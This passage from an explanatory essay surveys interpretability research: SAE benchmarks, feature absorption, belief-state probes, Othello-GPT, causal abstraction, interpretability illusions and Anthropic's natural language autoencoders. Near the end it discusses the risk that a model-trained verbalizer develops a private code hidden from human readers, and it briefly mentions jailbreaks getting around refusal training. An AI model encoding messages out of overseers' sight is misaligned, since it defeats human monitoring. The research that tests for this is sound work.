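In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made a larger and more realistic sample with 16,384 features. Two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a child can be active only when its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Siblings are never active at the same time, and some features tend to occur together. They scored each SAE feature by F1, which is 1 only if the SAE feature is active whenever its best-matching true feature is, and never otherwise.

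The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, reached about 0.88. It is trained to reconstruct the activation as well as possible from its first 128 features alone, then from its first 512, and so on. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so a linear method could read the features almost perfectly.

The condition for sparse coding given earlier, that an activation needs more than about K × log(N/K) numbers, helps to compare these results.

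| Test | True features (N) | Active at once (K) | K × ln(N/K) | Numbers available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 3,200 | 20 | 102 | 100 | TopK 99.9%, others almost none |
| The same, unequal frequencies | 3,200 | 20 | 102 | 100 | TopK 43%, others 7–9% |
| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | 4,096 | 3 | 22 | 128 | nearly all |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 34 | 210 | 768 | F1 up to 0.88 |

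If the unknown constant is about 1, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs at the limit of what is possible, but TopK's success shows that they did not exceed it. *SynthSAEBench* is well within that limit, so SAEs' errors on it probably have other causes. One is the size of the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used SAEs with 4,096 features, so even an SAE with a perfect score would miss three quarters of the true features, and an SAE that is too small can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing several true features into one. They defend this choice by arguing that SAEs for real language models are also too small.

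A reference sample can also test the scores that researchers use to judge SAEs on real models, where the true features are unknown. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested SAEBench, the standard collection of such scores. One of them measures how well deleting an SAE's features removes a misleading association from a probe. When the test deleted many features, SAEs that matched the true features less well scored higher. On a real language model, this score and a related one fell as the SAEs trained for longer.

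The most reliable score came from the 113 probing tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, but even that score distinguished poorly between variants of one design. Several other scores gave a different top result for each of three random seeds. Automatic descriptions of features could not be checked against known features, because synthetic features have no meaning to describe.

### Splitting and absorption

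Splitting occurs when one feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE, as "mathematics" might become "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in the language model Gemma 2 2B, where one SAE feature responded to tokens beginning with a lowercase l and another to tokens beginning with a capital L. According to *Many Are My Names* (2026), existing measurements show an average of about 1.5 to 3 features per concept. Splitting does little harm if someone finds all the resulting features.

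Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose that "tree" has the direction (1, 0) and "pine" adds (0, 1), so that an oak has the activation (1, 0) and a pine, which is also a tree, has (1, 1). With the penalty weight λ at 0.1, an SAE could describe them in two ways:

| Photograph | Correct description | Penalty | Absorbing description | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | tree 1 | 0.10 | tree 1 | 0.10 |
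| Pine | tree 1, pine 1 | 0.20 | "pine" 1.41 | 0.14 |

In the absorbing description, the "pine" feature points along (1, 1), so it includes the tree direction, and the "tree" feature is active for every tree except pines. An encoder can produce this description in a single step, with weights (1, −1) for tree and (0, 1.41) for pine. Both descriptions rebuild both activations exactly, but the absorbing one has the lower penalty, whereas SAEs depend on the correct description having the lowest.

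Chanin and colleagues showed this with four known features in 50-dimensional activations. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child and left the other two features intact.

They then looked for the effect in Gemma 2 2B, using first letters because they are easy to check. On the token "short", a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" was inactive, and a feature for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" feature pointed only slightly in the S direction, but it was active strongly enough to contribute about as much in that direction as the "starts with S" feature usually did. Deleting the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but deleting it after removing its S component had no significant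 effect.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. *C²R* (2026) proposes a training method that makes both splitting and absorption rarer. Because of absorption, a pragmascope could list "tree" with convincing example pictures, and that entry could still be wrong about a whole group of trees that nobody checked.

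In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about large dictionaries. They prove that, under certain conditions, if activations are sums of a few basic features, SAEs recover more of the most common features as they get larger. They give the example of someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree", which saves effort until the person wants to describe a tree standing alone. The theory also predicts that a parent feature lost through splitting will return once the SAE is large enough.

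The tests used two models that turn texts into embeddings, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 percent of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. For word prefixes, places and species, SAEs of one of the two largest sizes recovered both broad and narrow concepts best, but some broad concepts faded at middle sizes and then returned.

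These results fit the finding of Korznikov and colleagues that SAEs recover the most common features first, but they are harder to reconcile with the higher absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in wider SAEs. The sparsity setting may explain part of the difference. In the pine example, an SAE that limits the number of active features, instead of penalising their strengths, would gain nothing from absorption if the limit were two, but would have to absorb if it were one. However, Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in TopK SAEs, and the two teams used different models and concepts, so the cause of the difference remains uncertain.

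### Belief states in a hidden process

Sometimes a theory predicts what a network should contain. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used data from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is always in one of a few hidden states, emits a visible symbol at each step, and moves between states with fixed probabilities. The best possible predictor has to track the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. These probabilities are called the belief state.

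For example, a walker is either in a forest or on a beach and sends one word at each step. The word is "green" with probability 0.8 in the forest and 0.2 on the beach, and otherwise "blue". At the start, both places are equally likely. If the first word is "green", Bayes' rule gives

P(forest | green) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Between words, the walker changes place with probability 0.1. The probability of forest at the next step is therefore

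0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

If "blue" comes next, the same two calculations lower it to 0.43. If the words had come in the opposite order, it would be 0.57. A network that only counted words would produce the same value for both orders.

Shai and colleagues write both calculations as one formula. If η is the current belief state and x the new symbol, then

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾),

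where each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one particular state to another. For "green", the matrix is [[0.72, 0.08], [0.02, 0.18]]. It turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum gives (0.74, 0.26) again.

With two hidden states, every belief state is a point on a line between "certainly forest" and "certainly beach". With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols, the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

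Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the symbols of Mess3 without ever showing it the hidden states. They recorded its final activations, each a list of 64 numbers, for all possible inputs. The formula gave them the correct belief state b for every activation a, and they used linear regression to find the matrix W and constants c for which

b ≈ W a + c

was most accurate. When they plotted W a + c for all the activations, the fractal appeared.

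Regression on 64 numbers might produce a convincing picture by chance, so they shuffled the belief states among the inputs and repeated it. All the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20 percent of the data and plotted the rest, and it emerged gradually during training. Because W can be any matrix, the result also doesn't depend on the lengths and angles that a linear change to the network could alter.

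Mess3 has a weakness as a test, because its belief states are linearly equivalent to the probabilities of the next symbol. A network trained to output those probabilities might represent nothing more. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a good predictor must remember it to predict the third.

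The transformer kept such distinctions. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched differences in next-symbol probabilities (0.31). This structure was absent from the final layer and appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers, so measuring one layer at a time could have missed it.

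In the terminology of natural latents, the belief state is a mediator between past and future symbols. The translatability theorem didn't establish whether a network would compute a mediator, and these experiments show that some networks do. But future symbols don't usually determine the belief state, so it isn't necessarily a natural latent.

The regression is still a probe, since it needs the correct belief states as labels. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses groups of SAE features to search for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents without labels. It first checks the method on a toy model with a known shape. It warns that several features can form a triangle just by dividing one variable between them, in which case a single feature would predict as well as the whole triangle.

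### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each new disc flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between it and another disc of the same color. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal next moves using only lists of moves. Anyone who knows the rules can reconstruct the board from the moves, so the board serves as the reference value. But a network might predict legal moves without representing the board, which makes it a weaker reference value than one that someone built into the network.

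The study trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes were highly accurate, but linear ones did poorly. This suggested that the network represented the board nonlinearly, which would have been a problem for methods that find concepts by looking for directions.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) kept the probes linear but replaced the colour labels with "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" refers to the player whose turn it is. With these labels, the probes were highly accurate by the fourth layer. A probe on an untrained network served as the control.

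The labels mattered so much because a linear probe can't convert "mine" into colour. If a black disc is +1 and a white one −1, and Black's turn is +1 and White's −1, then the product of the two numbers is +1 when the disc is "mine", meaning it belongs to the player whose turn it is, and −1 otherwise. If the network stores this product, a black disc appears as +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. No weighted sum of the product and the turn can recover the colour in every case, but a nonlinear probe can recover it by multiplying them. "Mine" is also the more useful concept for the task, since the rules of Othello are the same for both players.

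The new description could also be used to change the network's behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how moving the activation for an empty square along the "mine" direction makes Othello-GPT predict moves as if the player had a disc there. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the linear probe succeeds even in a one-layer network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that earlier work also found linear representations of which discs a move flips. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which trained seven kinds of language model on the game, supports the claim that such models learn the board.

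The dispute was settled mostly in favour of linear representation, but the researchers had tested for the wrong concept even though they knew the board. A linear probe's poor result for "black" was correct for that one concept, but it was a mistake to treat it as a result about the board. A pragmascope that returned "mine" and "yours" would have been right, but a researcher checking its list for colours might have marked it wrong.

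In language models, too, researchers can sometimes work out from a task which variables a network should compute. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods for locating such variables. Distributed alignment search, which uses knowledge of the variable to learn where it is, performed best. SAE features did no better than individual units. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods brought substantial improvements in a later competition on the same benchmark. As in the Othello case, some of those variables might only need a different description.

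### From small networks to large ones

A method that passes these tests may still fail on a large language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso answer that failure is informative even if success isn't. Their synthetic activations are sums of directions by construction, which is the situation SAEs were designed for, so an SAE design that fails on them is unlikely to work elsewhere. This is mostly right, but it assumes that the synthetic activations aren't harder than a language model's in some other respect. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, or how strongly they overlap and occur together, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso admit that there may be "unknown unknowns".

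The benchmark's sample reproduces several patterns seen in real models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs have the best features despite poor reconstruction, and SAEs do worse than ordinary probes. These patterns were known before the benchmark existed, so reproducing them is weaker evidence than successfully predicting new ones would be.

Belief states provide such a prediction. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six published language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 different hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these processes for the study, so the language models are unlikely to have seen those 30 in training. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes on the activations after that point recovered the correct belief states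 with R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

The activations of one model had 4,096 numbers, and each probe was trained on only 1,000 positions, so it could have fitted almost any training labels. The evidence therefore comes from the 4,000 positions that Balcells and colleagues held out of training, where probes trained to predict shuffled belief states failed almost completely. Probes trained on one process recovered the belief states of similar processes better than those of dissimilar ones, as the theory predicts. Changing the activations also affected the models' predictions. Some results were weaker or absent in the smallest model.

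This is good evidence that a finding from toy transformers can carry over to networks trained on ordinary text. But Balcells and colleagues had selected processes that the models could predict nearly optimally, and a long string of Fs and Qs doesn't resemble ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that even if transformers track belief states in a wholly synthetic language, this doesn't show that they do so in a natural one. Nobody can write English as a hidden Markov model, so the paper plants a variable with eight known states in natural-looking text and tests whether transformers track the belief state there.

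## Tests that change the network and check the prediction

Anyone can check a thermometer's prediction by putting two bodies in contact. The closest equivalent for a neural network is to change something inside it. If an instrument indicates that part of the network holds a certain quantity, then putting a different value there should change the output in a predictable way.

Bau and colleagues forced units in a network to output zero, but they could predict only that the network would get worse at recognising some scenes. In a stronger test, researchers predict the exact answer the changed network will give.

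### Moving a sum from one run to another

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains such a test with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. A person might add a and b to get S, then add c to S. This algorithm has one inner variable, S. The network might work the same way, but we can't tell from its correct answers, because a network that adds b and c first would give the same ones.

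Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, can test this. A researcher runs the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), for which the answer is 15, and records the activations at the location that supposedly holds S. The researcher then runs the base input, (1, 2, 3), for which the answer is normally 6, overwrites that location with the recorded activations, and lets the later layers continue as usual. If the location holds a + b and the network uses it as hypothesized, the network will add 9 from the source run to 3 from the base run and answer 12.

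Other contents would usually give other answers.

| What the location holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| a and b as two separate numbers | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| a alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| b alone | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 |
| the finished total | 15 |
| nothing that the network uses | 6 |

This pair of inputs can't show whether the location stores a alone or b alone, but with the source (4, 7, 6) the answer would be 9 if it stores a and 11 if it stores b. If the researcher swaps the whole location, no choice of inputs can show whether it stores the sum or stores a and b side by side.

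An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables matches a part of the network, and changing a variable always has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the matching part. For the variable S, this means that every base (a, b, c) and every source (a′, b′, c′) must satisfy

network's answer after the swap = a′ + b′ + c.

If the numbers run from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs to check. Real networks rarely pass every time, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

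IIA = (pairs for which network and algorithm agree after the swap) / (pairs tested).

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1 for all variables means that every interchange intervention has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. For yes-or-no tasks, guessing gives an IIA of about 0.5.

A probe might read a + b from a location that the later layers ignore, but a swap there would leave the answer at 6. The swap therefore tests whether the information is present and whether the network uses it, which are two of Harding's conditions. Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The one based on BERT got 88 percent of a difficult test right and partly matched the logical algorithm behind the correct answers. The other got 46 percent and didn't match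 the algorithm.

However, somebody has to propose the algorithm first. Interchange interventions can test an entry on a pragmascope's list, but they can't produce the list.

### Finding the subspace to swap

A network may not keep a variable in units of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a small network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It computes

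h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8,

and a positive output means "true". For the input (1, 1), the two units are at (0.60, 1.28) and the output is 0.08. For (0, 1), they are at (−0.34, 0.94) and the output is −1.20.

Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and we want to swap in only the source's first input. The answer should become "true". But swapping in h₁ from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), and the output is −0.26, which means "false". The swap fails because the two units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so neither unit holds either input alone. If we first rotate the activation back by 20 degrees, its first coordinate is exactly x₁. Swapping that coordinate and rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network answers "true".

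Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the rotation by training. It rotates the base and source activations, copies a chosen number of coordinates from the source to the base, rotates back, and compares the network's answer with the algorithm's. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to make the two agree more often, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses the number of coordinates, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns it.

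Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are "true", and (A, B, C, C) is "false". One natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match and then compares the two results. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for these two results with an IIA of up to 1.00, whereas a search through groups of individual units reached only 0.60.

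They then checked for the ambiguity between a sum and its parts by training a second rotation inside the subspace for the first pair. If the subspace merely stored the objects, this rotation should have found one of them, but its IIA was only about 0.5. The network seems to store whether the two objects match without storing the objects themselves.

A BERT model gave the opposite result. DAS found a subspace for the variable "the first word implies the second", as "dog" implies "mammal", with an IIA of 1.00. But the second rotation split this subspace almost perfectly into representations of the two words (0.97 to 0.98). The original test therefore gave a perfect score both to a network that represented a relation and to one that represented the two words separately.

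These figures come from the same input pairs that trained the rotations, so they may be somewhat too high. A test on untrained networks points to the same risk, because IIA stayed near chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. Geiger and colleagues take this as evidence that DAS can't create entirely new behaviour from random structure, but it also means that a search through enough random directions will find some that happen to work.

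### When every algorithm fits every network

A rotation is a fairly restricted way of translating between activations and variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let the translation, which they call the alignment map, be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof mainly assumes that no layer loses information about the input and that, for every possible answer, each layer has some activation that produces it. Real networks plausibly come close to meeting these assumptions.

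The adding network shows roughly why this is true. Suppose it adds b and c first and never computes a + b. Each input has its own activation, so an unrestricted map can relabel the activation for (1, 2, 3) as "S = 3, c = 3" and the one for (4, 5, 6) as "S = 9, c = 6". Swapping in the second value of S gives "S = 9, c = 3", which the map translates back into an activation for which the network outputs 12. Every swap succeeds because the map itself does the addition.

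The experiments confirmed that such maps exist in practice. In the task with four objects, rotations had recovered the variables easily in the first layer and hardly at all in the third. A flexible nonlinear map gave nearly perfect IIA in all three layers, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network stores the variables. Untrained networks reached an IIA of over 80 percent.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Only the models with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task. But the nonlinear map matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size, including the sizes that never learn the task. In the largest model, a sufficiently complex map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model began to succeed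 only at around step 3,000.

These maps had a low IIA when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and they advise using linear maps if there is reason to believe that the network represents the variable linearly. Without such a reason, researchers have to trade the map's accuracy against its complexity, and they have no principle for deciding how complex it should be. Researchers who used probes had the same problem when deciding how powerful a probe could be. The scores of linear maps followed the largest model's own progress more closely, which might favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally.

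Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that the theorem is less damaging than it looks. They compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a naive definition, it is trivial for a physical system to implement a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the map is strange, because the map still gives someone control over the network. But they argue that not every such match explains the network's behavior, because people usually want an explanation to help them predict what a system will do in cases they haven't seen.

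Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. If the child really compares the results of two comparisons, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. A map tailored to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. The map must therefore be restricted to representations that the system itself can apply to new inputs. Linear maps are a reasonable first choice because later layers can easily read linearly encoded information, but other networks and tasks may need other restrictions.

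This is a good reply, and the failure on new names supports it. It also matches Wentworth's demand that a reading predict something in a broad range of contexts. But the reply replaces a fixed rule with a test that someone has to repeat for each new kind of input.

Geiger, Harding and Icard point out a related difficulty with errors. Suppose the network treats one pair of different objects as if they matched. An algorithm with a built-in exception for that pair fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network makes no error. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception, even though it fits slightly less well. The same problem arises with the phone mast disguised as a pine, because a classifier that calls it a tree might have the concept "tree or disguised mast".

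### Swaps that work through the wrong pathway

Restricting the map to rotations doesn't remove every false match. Aleksandar Makelov and others (2023) described an "interpretability illusion" in which a swap works by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

A hypothetical image classifier has a layer with two directions. The value along the first is +1 for photographs with trees and −1 for others, but later layers don't use it. The value along the second is 0 for every photograph, but the classifier would output "forest" if it rose to 1, although it normally recognises forests by other means. A photograph without trees has the activation (−1, 0), and one with trees has (1, 0). Swapping their values along either direction alone doesn't change the output, because later layers don't use the first direction and both photographs have the same value along the second.

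Now swap along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71). The two photographs are at −0.71 and 0.71 on this line, so the swap moves the activation by

1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1),

from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The network answers "forest". A researcher could conclude that the diagonal is how the network uses trees to recognise forests, but the network never does this on its own.

Zhengxuan Wu and others replied in 2024 that a direction can genuinely represent a concept even if later layers don't use part of it. Suppose a layer's activations are (1, 1) for photographs with trees and (−1, −1) for the others, and later layers use only the second number. The layer still represents trees along the diagonal, even though the first number has no effect.

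Both sides have a point, and we can tell these two examples apart by where the activation ends up. The first swap moves it to (0, 1), which no photograph produces, while the second moves it to (1, 1), where photographs with trees lie. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines swaps that create unfamiliar activations like (0, 1) and separates harmless cases from harmful ones.

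Even this check can fail. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe false matches in which both directions are active in normal use. One direction separates the inputs by some property and the other steers the output. DAS can connect them even though the network doesn't. To demonstrate this, the researchers chose a rule that English speakers don't follow, that a sentence about a man takes "is" and one about a woman takes "are". They still found a subspace in the language model Pythia 1B where swapping the subject's gender changed the number of the verb.

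They used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activation and then applies any invertible linear map to two of its coordinates. The example with trees suggests why the added flexibility matters. The two groups of photographs are 2 apart along the first direction, and a swap along a single rotated direction can push the activation by at most half that distance, or 1, along the second. A general linear map can multiply that push by any factor. Rotations are therefore safer, but *Parasite Features* proves that they can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions.

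### Benchmarks for locating and steering

The case of gender and verbs is harmless because nobody would believe it. A more plausible one comes from MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where DAS did better than SAE features. One of its tasks is to find the variable "carry the one" in a model that adds two-digit numbers. 27 + 64 is 91 and needs a carry, but 18 + 11 doesn't. If someone copies the "no carry" value from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 81 instead of 91.

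Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 percent of these sums right, but DAS with rotations couldn't locate the carry variable. With the slightly more flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues found a subspace where interventions changed the answer by ten, as intended. They then cast doubt on this apparent success by moving activations to many points in the two-dimensional subspace and recording the answers. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the perpendicular one. When they ran the same test on a genuine rule, that singular subjects take singular verbs, the inputs' activations lay in the regions that produced their own answers.

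Removing the two-dimensional subspace altogether lowered accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, compared with an average of 99.12 percent after removing random subspaces of the same size. If the model depended on this subspace to carry the one, accuracy should have fallen far more. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't depend on it, but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

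The result makes scores on benchmarks for locating variables harder to interpret. A method that found this subspace would score higher on the carry task than DAS with rotations, although we would learn less from it about how the model adds. A benchmark could guard against this by also testing whether removing the subspace impairs the model.

Steering is an easier goal, because it requires only that changing the activations produces the desired behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of making two Gemma 2 models write about a given concept, and methods of detecting the concept in text. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models better than any method that changed their activations or weights. For detection, simple methods such as taking the difference between average activations with and without the concept did best. SAEs were not competitive on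 either task.

The success of prompting doesn't count against the other methods as ways to measure concepts, because prompting doesn't show where a model represents a concept. The poor results for SAEs matter more, because strengthening a feature that really is the model's direction for a concept should bring that concept into the text without spoiling the rest. But steering could also fail because the researcher mislabeled the feature or changed it by the wrong amount, so a failure doesn't prove that the direction is meaningless.

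### What observations, interventions and counterfactuals can support

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself support claims on a higher one. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests unless a jailbreak, a specially written prompt, gets around its training.

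| Rung | Question | What an answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do activations in this layer predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer helps to produce refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal on the prompts tested | Whether this is the model's only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
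| Counterfactual | What change would have made the model refuse this particular jailbreak? | That change would have worked in this run | Whether it would work for other prompts |

Probe accuracies and descriptions of SAE features belong on the first rung, and interchange interventions and steering belong on the second. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. They had to decide for themselves which rung ordinary verbs such as "encodes" belonged on, so the figure depends partly on how readers understand those words. They attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

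Researchers can test counterfactual claims about a network's activations by running it again on the same prompt with one activation changed. Such claims are harder to check in people, because nobody can give the same patient a drug and also withhold it. But to find out what a network would have said if it had not detected a tree, researchers also have to know which change to the activations means "no tree" and nothing else. They then have to decide what to hold fixed, such as whether later layers may react to the change.

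If swapping a component produces the predicted answer, the component is sufficient to control that answer, but it may not be necessary. Researchers often call such a component "the mechanism", which implies that it is necessary and that nothing else does the same job. The carry subspace in Llama, for example, could control the answer, but the model added almost as well without it. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both whether restoring a component brings a behaviour back and whether disrupting it takes the behaviour away. Even if a component passes both tests, the network may have a second pathway that can produce the same behaviour.

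Some researchers ask for evidence that a steering direction works on other kinds of text, affects one concept without disturbing others, and combines predictably with other changes. A direction that makes a model more polite on one set of prompts may also make it more formal, or its effect may depend on something peculiar to those prompts.

Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, think such demands are excessive and argue for judging interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. If a steering direction makes a model refuse harmful requests, it may not matter whether "refusal" is the right name for it. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is informative about another only if it rules out explanations that would work for the first but not the second. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question.

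The precision a reading needs depends on its use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only the right subspace for a group of related concepts, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual directions within it. The planes that different SAEs divide in different ways might therefore be good enough for steering, even if nobody knows which directions within them are the real ones.

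## Readings taken from large language models in use

Researchers can't mark a reading from a commercial language model such as Anthropic's Claude right or wrong, because nobody deliberately put concepts into the model and no theory predicts more than a few of the things it represents. They have to check the reading against other evidence, such as the model's behaviour, its training data or a different instrument. In 2026, Anthropic published two instruments for such models, both of which return words.

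### Describing an activation in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a short text about one activation, then tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but uses text instead of a list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for three Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

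1. They run the model on some text and record the activation h at one token, usually in a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a fixed request to describe an activation. One token in the request is a placeholder, and h replaces the numbers that normally stand for that token. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets of text.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the text without seeing h, and a simple linear step turns its last activation into a guess, ĥ.
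4. The error is the squared distance |h − ĥ|². Training adjusts the reconstructor to make the error smaller. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it gets a higher reward when the error is lower, and training makes highly rewarded texts more likely.

All activations are scaled to length one, so the activation for the earlier photograph of trees and snow changes from (2.2, 1.6) to (0.81, 0.59). Suppose the verbalizer writes "trees with some snow" and the reconstructor guesses (0.75, 0.66), giving an error of 0.009. If the text is just "snow" and the guess is (1, 0), the error is 0.38, so the verbalizer learns to mention the trees. But "a snowy forest in Norway" could score as well as the accurate text if the reconstructor makes the same guess from it.

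The overall score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle layer's activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and write what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. They first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on these summaries, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

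### How often the descriptions are false

The reward does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the verbalizer could in principle develop a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. But in early experiments without the initial training on summaries, some runs drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The texts are readable because of that initial training and a penalty for drifting too far, not because readable texts rebuild activations better.

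They also tested the NLAs on five tasks in which they could predict what an activation should contain. Results improved with training on all five, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent.

Many details in the NLA's texts are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller model identify and judge every checkable claim about the input. They found false claims at "a substantial rate", which stayed roughly the same throughout training. For a rhyme about a carrot, the NLA quoted an introductory line that wasn't in the input. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the texts for recurring themes.

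This check works only for claims about the input. If an NLA indicates that the model plans to rhyme with "rabbit", there is no text to compare that claim with, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested it by changing the model's activation. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the NLA's description, changed related words, and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two resulting activations to the model's own activation. This made the model end the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time.

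### Whether rebuilding is better than copying

Wentworth criticized automated interpretability on the grounds that training a network to copy people's descriptions discovers nothing. This criticism applies only partly to an NLA, which first learns to imitate summaries but is then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on the activation and not on anyone's opinion of it. The FVE roughly doubled during reinforcement learning, so the texts came to carry information that the imitated summaries had lacked.

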